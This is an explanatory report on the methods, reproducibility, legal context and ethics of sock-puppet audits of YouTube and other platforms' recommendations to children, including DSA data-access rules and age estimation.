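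Audits agree better about language. Hamidy (2024), in *Why Culture and Philosophy Matter for the Studies of Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, had users with clean browsers set to English watch Russian-language videos about the annexation of Crimea. Most of the users appeared to YouTube to be in the United States. They got 2,841 recommendations in Russian and nine in any language other than Russian or Ukrainian. The topic explains part of this, since few people outside the region make videos about Crimea, but the Russian-child sock puppets in Bishkek and the Ukrainian panel showed the same pattern.

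### Which choices change the answer

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2024), the final version of their 2023 paper, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand measured how much an auditor's choices affect an audit's results. After seeding their sock puppets, they opened a starting video, followed five ten-step routes of recommendations from it and joined the routes into a "recommendation tree". They collected 96 trees, changing one choice at a time.

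The study compared the trees on three measures. Popularity was the recommended videos' average view count. Topic similarity was a score that a language model computed from titles and descriptions. Channel variety was measured as entropy, which is 0 bits if one channel supplies every recommendation and about 5.3 bits if 40 channels supply one each. The study compared each position in a tree only with the same position in another tree, and used identical crawls to correct for noise.

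The table gives the popularity results. A negative number means identical crawls differed from each other more than crawls with different settings did.

| What the team changed | Shift in average views, in millions (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Starting video, after a mainstream history | 1.5 (0.7 to 2.3) |
| Starting video, after a fringe history | 2.9 (2.7 to 3.1) |
| Watch history, with a mainstream starting video | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) |
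| Watch history, with a fringe starting video | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.2) |
| First step or tenth step | 5.9 (5.0 to 6.7) |
| Logged in or cookies only | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.0) |
| Half of each video or a quarter | −1.0 (−3.5 to 1.5) |
| Top or bottom of the list | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.0) |

The starting video generally mattered more than the 32 videos before it, but the number of steps from it mattered most. At the first step, the recommendations were as varied as if 24 channels had supplied equal shares. By the tenth, that number had fallen to about nine. An auditor who reports only the end of a long walk will therefore find less variety than one who reports the beginning.

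The reassuring results in the lower half of the table are weaker than they look. Chandio and colleagues advise auditors to save money by skipping logins and playing only part of each video, but most of the tests behind this advice compared four trees with four others. The interval for playing half or a quarter of a video is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of changing the starting video. The team also reports no significant difference between the top and bottom of the list, but its figures show a significant difference in topic, about as large as the effect of changing the watch history.

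Nobody outside YouTube knows exactly how its recommender behaves, so an auditor can't check which method gives the right answer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, in *Auditing the audits* (2024), avoided this problem by simulating a platform like Twitter. Volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded the tweets they saw and liked, and the researchers trained a model on this data to predict likes and retweets. They built feeds for 6,363 real accounts, ranking tweets either by predicted engagement or from newest to oldest, and audited these feeds with different designs.

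Sock puppets that followed between 10 and 100 accounts understated the effect of the ranking. For them, the typical tweet in the engagement feed was about two hours older than in the newest-first feed. With a realistic number of followed accounts, the gap was 3.7 hours. (One sentence in the paper suggests that following few accounts overstates the effect, but its data show the opposite.)

Reading too few tweets caused the reverse error, overstating how much the engagement feed reduced the variety of authors. The engagement feed had 40% less variety than the newest-first feed in the first ten tweets, but 30% less in sessions of realistic length. An auditor of children's recommendations faces a similar choice between saving the first six videos and saving 300.

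Averages can also hide differences between groups. Across all users, the simulated ranking amplified right-wing politicians most. But when the researchers split users by their politics, the ranking mostly showed people politicians they agreed with. Far-left users, for example, got 42% more tweets from communist members of parliament than in the newest-first feed. An audit that averaged Kyrgyz-watching and Russian-watching children could also hide opposite effects. The simulation left out the feedback between what people click and what they see next, so its exact numbers don't apply to YouTube.

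### Repeating an audit

The most thorough attempt to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits is *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, for which Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months rebuilding two audits and part of a third. One of the original teams had published incomplete code, and another's link to its code didn't work. TikTok's page structure also changed several times during the work.

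In early 2025, they ran pairs of accounts, a control and one that watched some videos for longer, liked them or followed their creators. Their results differed from the originals in several ways:

| | Earlier audits | 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest signal | following a creator | watching |
| Effect of watching past 75% of a video | little extra | strong at four times the video's length |
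| Similarity of two identical accounts' feeds, by hashtags | 35% | 10% |

TikTok may have changed its recommender. But Mosnar and colleagues had also corrected mistakes in the earlier designs, such as watching the videos of interest for less time than the others, and had to replace out-of-date hashtags. They didn't have the recommendations that the original teams had collected, so they couldn't separate changes in the algorithm from changes in the videos.

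The choice of measure also affected the results. Under a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds from accounts in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds from accounts in the same country. Under a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or part of one, similarity was about 65% between most countries and 80% to 90% within a country.

Fewer audits of YouTube have been repeated. The clearest repeats are the eating-disorder tests that the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran in 2024 and 2026. Hamidy also collected Crimea recommendations three times in 2020. In the second collection, 40% of the results matched the first. This overstates how stable the recommendations were, because the users watched a new list of videos, drawn from those YouTube had recommended most often the first time.

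By May 2023, 90% of the videos in Hamidy's records were no longer available at their original links, after YouTube shut down major Russian propaganda channels. People can no longer use those links to check the labels against the videos.

### Why findings expire

YouTube keeps changing how it ranks videos. Chandio and colleagues used a starting video about "Slapgate", the 2022 incident at the Oscars, so their advice on audits that use fewer resources probably applies to the recommender as it was around that year. YouTube has since begun using Gemini to shortlist videos, and the Kyrgyz audit may also predate that change.

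Interface changes can make an audit impossible to repeat exactly. YouTube's homepage is now empty for new visitors, so nobody can repeat Escher and colleagues' test of it in its original form. If a new team played a starter video first and found a lower Kyrgyz share, it wouldn't know whether YouTube had changed or the starter video had caused the difference. Using a dozen varied starter videos and reporting the full range of results would help separate the two.

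A child who opens YouTube in a clean browser now sees an empty page instead of the earlier even mix of Kyrgyz and Russian videos. The child has to search or follow a link first, and the Kyrgyz audit found its clearest tilt toward Russian in search.

New videos can make a finding out of date even if the recommender stays the same. *YouTube Filling With Horrifying AI Slop for Children* (Landymore) describes a New York Times investigation of more than 1,000 Shorts that YouTube recommended to young children. It found that the algorithm heavily promoted AI-generated videos. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026) describes one channel of AI-generated videos, Suno Kids TV, which shows animated animals and sing-along songs. Cheap production could fill children's recommendations with wordless cartoons, or with Kyrgyz ones if someone made them, and either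 would change the Kyrgyz share.

Shorts may also follow different rules from longer videos. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared two kinds of sock puppet on four political topics. One watched every Short for three seconds. The other watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated the title. The researchers added up the relevance of the recommendations over 50 steps, where a perfect score would be about 100.

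Selective watching raised the score from 8.1 to 15.9 for videos about Russia in general, but only from 5.1 to 5.8 for the South China Sea dispute. Watch time affected recommendations on Shorts, although Chandio and colleagues had found no significant effect for longer videos. One weakness is that GPT-4o both set the watch time and scored the results. If it wrongly classified some kind of video as relevant, the sock puppet would watch more of those videos, and the extra ones would wrongly raise the score.

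### Sock puppets that never get bored

Some of the drift away from Kyrgyz in the Kyrgyz audit may come from the script choosing videos at random, without a child's likes and dislikes. When a Kyrgyz-child sock puppet landed on an English video by chance, it played the video, and YouTube could treat that as interest. A child who disliked the video might have left after a few seconds, which would have given YouTube a different signal. The script could also understate the drift, since a child who loved the video would have drifted faster.

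Audits can also reach different conclusions about age depending on whether their accounts scroll or search. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran accounts aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. While the accounts only scrolled, harm rates differed by age in France and Sweden. When they searched for harmful terms, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful and the age differences narrowed. The rise in harmful content was temporary. The labels came from a model that agreed only moderately with native speakers (a kappa of 0.42), so small differences deserve little weight.

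*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, argues that simple crawlers fail to reproduce how teenagers behave. It attributes exposure to harmful videos to regulation, the platforms' algorithms and even passive browsing, rather than to who the user is. If the same holds for YouTube, auditors should put more effort into simulating how a child watches than into choosing the account's birth date.

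### Sock puppets driven by language models

Some researchers now let a language model decide what the sock puppet does. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around the 2024 American election. They wrote 14 personas from census and survey data and gave each to 80 accounts. GPT-4o read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

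X's algorithmic feed contained 39% more toxic posts than the newest-first feed of followed accounts (5.4% of posts versus about 3.9%). It also contained 23% more right-leaning posts. Toxic posts rose by 80% for left-leaning personas but did not change significantly for right-leaning ones.

Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location while keeping the persona's behaviour the same had no average effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But 26 of the 252 effects on individual personas were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and some were in opposite directions. This suggests that audits of recommendations to children should test the effect of a stated age separately for each kind of viewing.

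Morosini and colleagues did not check whether their agents behave like real people. They argue that this was unnecessary because artificial habits shared by two accounts cancel out when the accounts are compared. That holds if the habits add the same amount to both results, but not if X responds to them differently for a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old. The researchers also prompted the agents to act on at least one post in five, and they acknowledge that the model's habits may affect how much amplification they measured. The method is therefore better suited to testing the effect of age than to estimating what a typical user sees.

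The lack of comparison with real viewers matters more for children. The youngest personas on X were adults, and the sock puppets in the Shorts study chose videos by title, which a four-year-old can't read. Dagtas and colleagues report no comparison with real viewers either. A direct test would be to record the videos offered to a child and the one the child picked, then show a model the same thumbnails. The model should predict the child's choice better than a script that always picks the first video. Otherwise, using the model makes the audit more expensive but no more realistic.

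Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, assigned sock puppets emotional preferences, had them choose videos, and found that recommendations reinforced negative emotions. Two audits without such preferences found recommendations becoming more positive. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found this in recommendations following politically sensitive Shorts. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that anger declined along chains of longer videos, while in Shorts joy rose from the first recommendation. All three could be right, because a viewer who keeps choosing angry videos may get more of them, while one who lets the feed run may get cheerful ones.

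*AutoLike* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the actions that push a feed toward a chosen topic and tone. This method could show how far a feed can be pushed, but not how often a child's ordinary viewing would push it that far.

### When the platform notices the script

Platforms look for automated accounts, mainly to stop spam and manipulation. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit there. X temporarily locked some of the language-model accounts, though the researchers found no sign that this affected one test group more than another.

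YouTube could keep serving a suspected bot but show it generic recommendations, which would be harder to notice than a ban. If it did this to 30% of the sock puppets for each of two personas, a true gap of 20 points between the personas would shrink to about 14. If it suspected one persona more often than the other, it could create a gap where none existed. Running two identical sock puppets might not reveal the problem, because YouTube might treat both as bots.

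The account's own data can help, but it is easy to misread. Likes and follows were missing from most of Mosnar and colleagues' TikTok records. This looked like a response to bots, but the team found the same gap in the records of real people who used only the website. Actions in the phone app appeared normally. An audit in a computer's browser may therefore miss signals that count on a phone, where many children watch.

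### A checklist for reading an audit

1. **Comparison.** What would the recommendations have looked like under the stated alternative, and did the researchers measure it in the same way?
2. **Date.** When did the sock puppets run, and has YouTube changed that surface since?
3. **Noise.** How many separate trials were there, and how much did identical ones differ?
4. **Last video.** Did every trial end its seeding on the same video? If so, that video may explain the result.
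5. **"No difference".** How large an effect could the test have missed?
6. **Behaviour.** Did the script do anything a child wouldn't, and could that have caused the finding?
7. **Lost accounts.** How many did the platform block, and did it block one persona more than another?
8. **Records.** Did the team publish its code, seed videos and saved recommendations, so that someone else can repeat the audit and tell a change in YouTube from a change in method?
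9. **Reach.** Does the headline claim cover devices, ages or surfaces that the sock puppets never tried?

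## Terms of service, data access and age checks

Anyone who repeats one of these audits will probably break YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), which ban automated access by robots or scrapers, except for public search engines and people with YouTube's written permission. The terms also ban anything that distorts the measurement of genuine engagement, and they limit viewing to personal, non-commercial use. A script that plays ten Kyrgyz cartoons and saves the recommendations breaks the first rule and arguably the other two. A researcher who runs the sock puppet by hand avoids breaking the first rule, but arguably still breaks the others.

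The rules on false ages are less clear. In 2017, YouTube's *Terms of Service* required anyone who opened an account to give accurate and complete information, but the 2023 version has no such sentence. It sets a minimum age of 13, with an exception for younger children whose parents enable their use. Users under 18 also declare that they have a parent's permission, so a researcher who opens an account for an invented 13-year-old makes a false declaration. A researcher who uses a logged-out sock puppet doesn't declare an age.

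YouTube can suspend accounts that seriously or repeatedly break its terms. A suspension could ruin an audit that needs the same account for a month, but it hardly matters when every trial uses a disposable browser.

### What YouTube gives researchers

YouTube runs a programme that gives academics expanded use of its Data API. According to YouTube's *How it works*, they can get metadata, such as titles and view counts, for every public video. Only people at accredited universities can apply, which rules out campaign groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

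The programme lists 60 countries, none in Central Asia. The list omits all four countries where Escher and colleagues ran or tried their audit: Kyrgyzstan, Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. The team's American members work in an eligible country, but the co-author at a university in Bishkek does not, although YouTube encourages academics in unlisted countries to apply. The team also found that the API, like YouTube Kids, doesn't support Kyrgyzstan. An outsider can still look up a Kyrgyz channel's videos, as the team did, but probably can't use the API to find what is popular in the country.

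YouTube's *Program Terms & Conditions* limit researchers to approved topics and ask them to send YouTube a copy of each paper a week before publication, though YouTube has no control over the paper's contents. They also forbid sharing the data with anyone else, which is awkward for auditors, who need to publish their records so that others can repeat the work.

Google has a separate programme for researchers at institutions in the European Union. According to Google's *Researcher engagement* page, it is open to people affiliated with non-profit bodies if their research helps explain the effects of Google's services in the EU. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a nonprofit that monitors platforms, writes that YouTube permits scraping under this programme. A team in Bratislava could therefore get permission for scraping that would breach the terms if a team in Bishkek did it. Tech Policy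 Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* argues that limiting access to researchers based in the EU conflicts with EU law.

Neither programme lists any record of what YouTube recommended to whom. The data covers videos, channels, comments and playlists, so it could help researchers measure the supply of Kyrgyz cartoons, but not whether YouTube recommended them to a child.

### What EU law requires for children

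The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and places extra duties on the largest, including YouTube. Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. It also bans adverts based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. It does not ban personalised video recommendations to children.

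The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to minors. Penalties include fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

These platforms must also offer a recommender that does not rely on profiling. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adds in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should stop collecting data to profile users while they have this option switched on. Auditors could use the option as a baseline for measuring steering by seeding two identical sock puppets, switching it on for one and comparing what YouTube recommends to each. Because YouTube's homepage can go blank without a watch history, the comparison might work only in the sidebar or search.

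The DSA concerns risks within the EU, so it does not help families in Bishkek. A team in Latvia could use it to study whether YouTube steers Latvian-speaking children toward Russian, but the team would have to make the plausible but untested argument that language shift is a risk to minors or to fundamental rights.

### Asking for the platform's own records

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. The regulator decides on requests for YouTube data because Google's European company is in Ireland.

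| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | researchers free of commercial interests, including at non-profits | researchers at a research organisation, vetted by a regulator |
| Where | the platform itself | an EU portal, then the regulator |
| What they can get | anything publicly accessible | data the platform holds, if the research needs it |
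| Must concern | systemic risks in the EU | systemic risks in the EU |

The first route supports sock-puppet audits more than it may seem to. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, argues that it covers scraping, which can show what platforms present to users rather than what they claim to. The European Commission has since fined X €120 million under the DSA. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, one of the Commission's objections was that X blocked independent researchers from scraping. YouTube would probably struggle to enforce its ban on scraping against a researcher who qualifies. It is less clear that recommendations on a supervised child's account count as publicly accessible.

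The second route could help to separate what YouTube offers children from what they pick, which sock puppets can't do. For example, a researcher could ask what share of the videos on the homepages of supervised accounts in Latvia was in Latvian, and compare it with the share among the videos those children played.

Getting such data is hard. A delegated act, a set of detailed rules the European Commission adopted in 2025, created the portal for applications. On the day the portal opened, 28 October 2025, two computer scientists and a lawyer at Dutch universities asked for TikTok data on political content in Romania. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026, after about 80 working days. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator did not accept that the applicants were university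 researchers, because their proof was not in one of its official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officer from the start.

A request about children's recommendations would probably have to meet an even higher standard, since it involves data about minors. No such request is known to have succeeded. In March 2026, Goanta and Iamnitchi were not aware of a successful application on any topic. By 19 May, regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an undated note from the Irish law firm Matheson,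 the Irish regulator had not yet ordered a platform to hand over data. Regulators may have approved some requests since these sources were published.

Britain, which is outside the DSA, has similar problems. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises an expert group's finding that researchers still face significant barriers to data on subjects including children's wellbeing and online safety.

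### Sock puppets as a compliance test

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, January 2026) examines the first round of these audits and proposes adding sock puppets to them.

YouTube's auditors, from the accounting firm EY, wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorts minors from adults. Their public report gives no method or error rate. They may have put these in the confidential version, which Solarova and colleagues could not see. Meta's auditors avoided the problem by accepting users' stated ages. TikTok's auditors gave no opinion on its protection of minors because the Commission was already investigating the company.

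The proposed test would use two sets of accounts, aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries. Each account would first search for and watch videos on its interest, such as gaming, then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The researchers would count the adverts that matched the interest. If the minors did not get significantly fewer of these adverts than the adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

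The accounts are well designed, but the rule for interpreting the result is flawed. If the minors saw five matching adverts and the adults saw ten, the difference would not be significant (p is about 0.30), so the platform would be found guilty under the rule. If the counts were 50 and 100, the difference would be highly significant and the platform would be cleared, even though the minors had seen ten times as many matching adverts. The law bans all profiled adverts to minors, so showing minors fewer than adults see is not enough to comply.

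A gaming advert beside a gaming video doesn't prove profiling, because a platform can match adverts to videos without knowing anything about the viewer. A better test would have the gaming accounts watch cookery videos for a while and check whether they still saw gaming adverts. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, the same group's study of TikTok, used a better measure, the gap between accounts with different interests.

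Solarova and colleagues acknowledge the limits of sock puppets and want them to complement the yearly audits, which also cover things sock puppets cannot reveal, such as a company's security and internal procedures.

### When the platform guesses the viewer's age

All these comparisons assume that a platform treats an account as having the age the researcher entered. But YouTube increasingly estimates age from what people watch. It seemed to do this for logged-out viewers when Tracking Exposed tested it in 2022, and Google now does it for account holders too.

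YouTube's age estimates create a problem for matched pairs. If a 13-year-old and a 30-year-old account watch the same cartoons, YouTube may decide that both belong to children. The audit would find no difference between the ages, even if YouTube treats viewers it believes to be adults very differently. Having the adult account watch videos aimed at adults would avoid this, but then the accounts would differ in more than age. Researchers can't easily reverse YouTube's estimate, because a fictional adult has no identity document to submit.

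Auditors can at least save every age notice and check each account's restrictions at the start and end of a trial. In the EU they may need to check more often, because the EDPB's guidelines advise platforms not to store a user's estimated age permanently on the basis of Article 28 alone. A platform that follows this advice may estimate an account's age repeatedly and get different results.

Minimum-age laws change which child personas are realistic. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms, including YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Under-16s can still watch YouTube without logging in, and the law does not cover YouTube Kids. An auditor imitating a 14-year-old in Sydney can therefore no longer open an account that gives that age. The realistic choices are a logged-out browser with no history, a parent's account or an account with a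 false adult age.

If more children watch logged out, audits such as the Kyrgyz one will describe them better, and tests of teenage accounts will apply to fewer of them. The change would also affect safety, because parental controls and many of the limits on recommendations to teenagers depend on an account. Many younger children never had one. In Ofcom's 2022 survey, cited by Tracking Exposed, only 27% of British children aged eight to 11 had their own YouTube profile. Researchers should therefore survey how children watch before any new audit in a country with such a law, so that they know which personas to build.

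### False signals and other costs

Escher and colleagues chose sock puppets partly to avoid "ethically-thorny" large-scale surveillance of children. But auditors who use sock puppets deceive a company and put false data into a system that real children use.

The amount of false data varies widely between audits. The large political audit by Haroon and colleagues played about ten million seed videos. The Kyrgyz team played each of its ten Kyrgyz cartoons 47 times in the main browsing experiment. If YouTube counted them, 47 extra plays would be negligible for a Russian hit with 200 million views but would add more than 2% to the count of a Kyrgyz cartoon with 2,000.

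The order in which a sock puppet plays videos could affect YouTube's recommendations more than the number of plays. A sock puppet that goes from a Kyrgyz cartoon to an English song by random clicking gives YouTube slight evidence that viewers of one like the other. An audit could therefore slightly strengthen the drift it was measuring, especially in small languages, which have the fewest real viewers to outweigh the effect. Auditors can limit the damage by using many different seed videos, running only as many trials as the statistics need and never pressing "like" unless they are testing that button. The false views may also cost advertisers money.

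Labelling videos as Kyrgyz or Russian is dull, but labelling self-harm videos for hours can be distressing. These audits avoid showing such material to children, but adults still have to watch it. Software could do a first pass, with people checking only a sample.

Escher and colleagues raise the separate ethical problem that researchers from rich countries often treat local partners as translators or data collectors and never report back. Escher's team developed its questions with Kyrgyz colleagues and the families, and tested remedies parents could use without YouTube's cooperation.

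### Test accounts as evidence

No published court judgment or regulator's decision about YouTube's recommendations to children appears to rest on test accounts. Such accounts have played a larger part in cases against other platforms. For example, New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 partly on the basis of decoy Facebook and Instagram accounts set up as children's.

The closest equivalent for YouTube may be in EY's audit. The auditors tested whether YouTube's recommendation settings worked by comparing its recommendations before and after changing the settings. This is a small sock-puppet test, but it checks whether a setting has any effect, not what YouTube shows to children.

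The EU's rules for the yearly audits require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but don't define a threshold. Sock-puppet results could meet that standard, but the company's lawyers would ask how much the results differed between identical accounts, and several published audits of YouTube don't include that information. A recording of a harmful video on a 13-year-old's homepage is much harder to dispute than a claim that 13-year-olds get twice as many harmful videos as adults.

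Parents may not be able to use such evidence, because, as Peers notes, the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the DSA. The Commission can use it, and doesn't need an audit to prove the whole case, because the largest platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators. If an audit found that 13-year-olds and adults got the same share of harmful Shorts, the Commission could ask YouTube for the data on real accounts.
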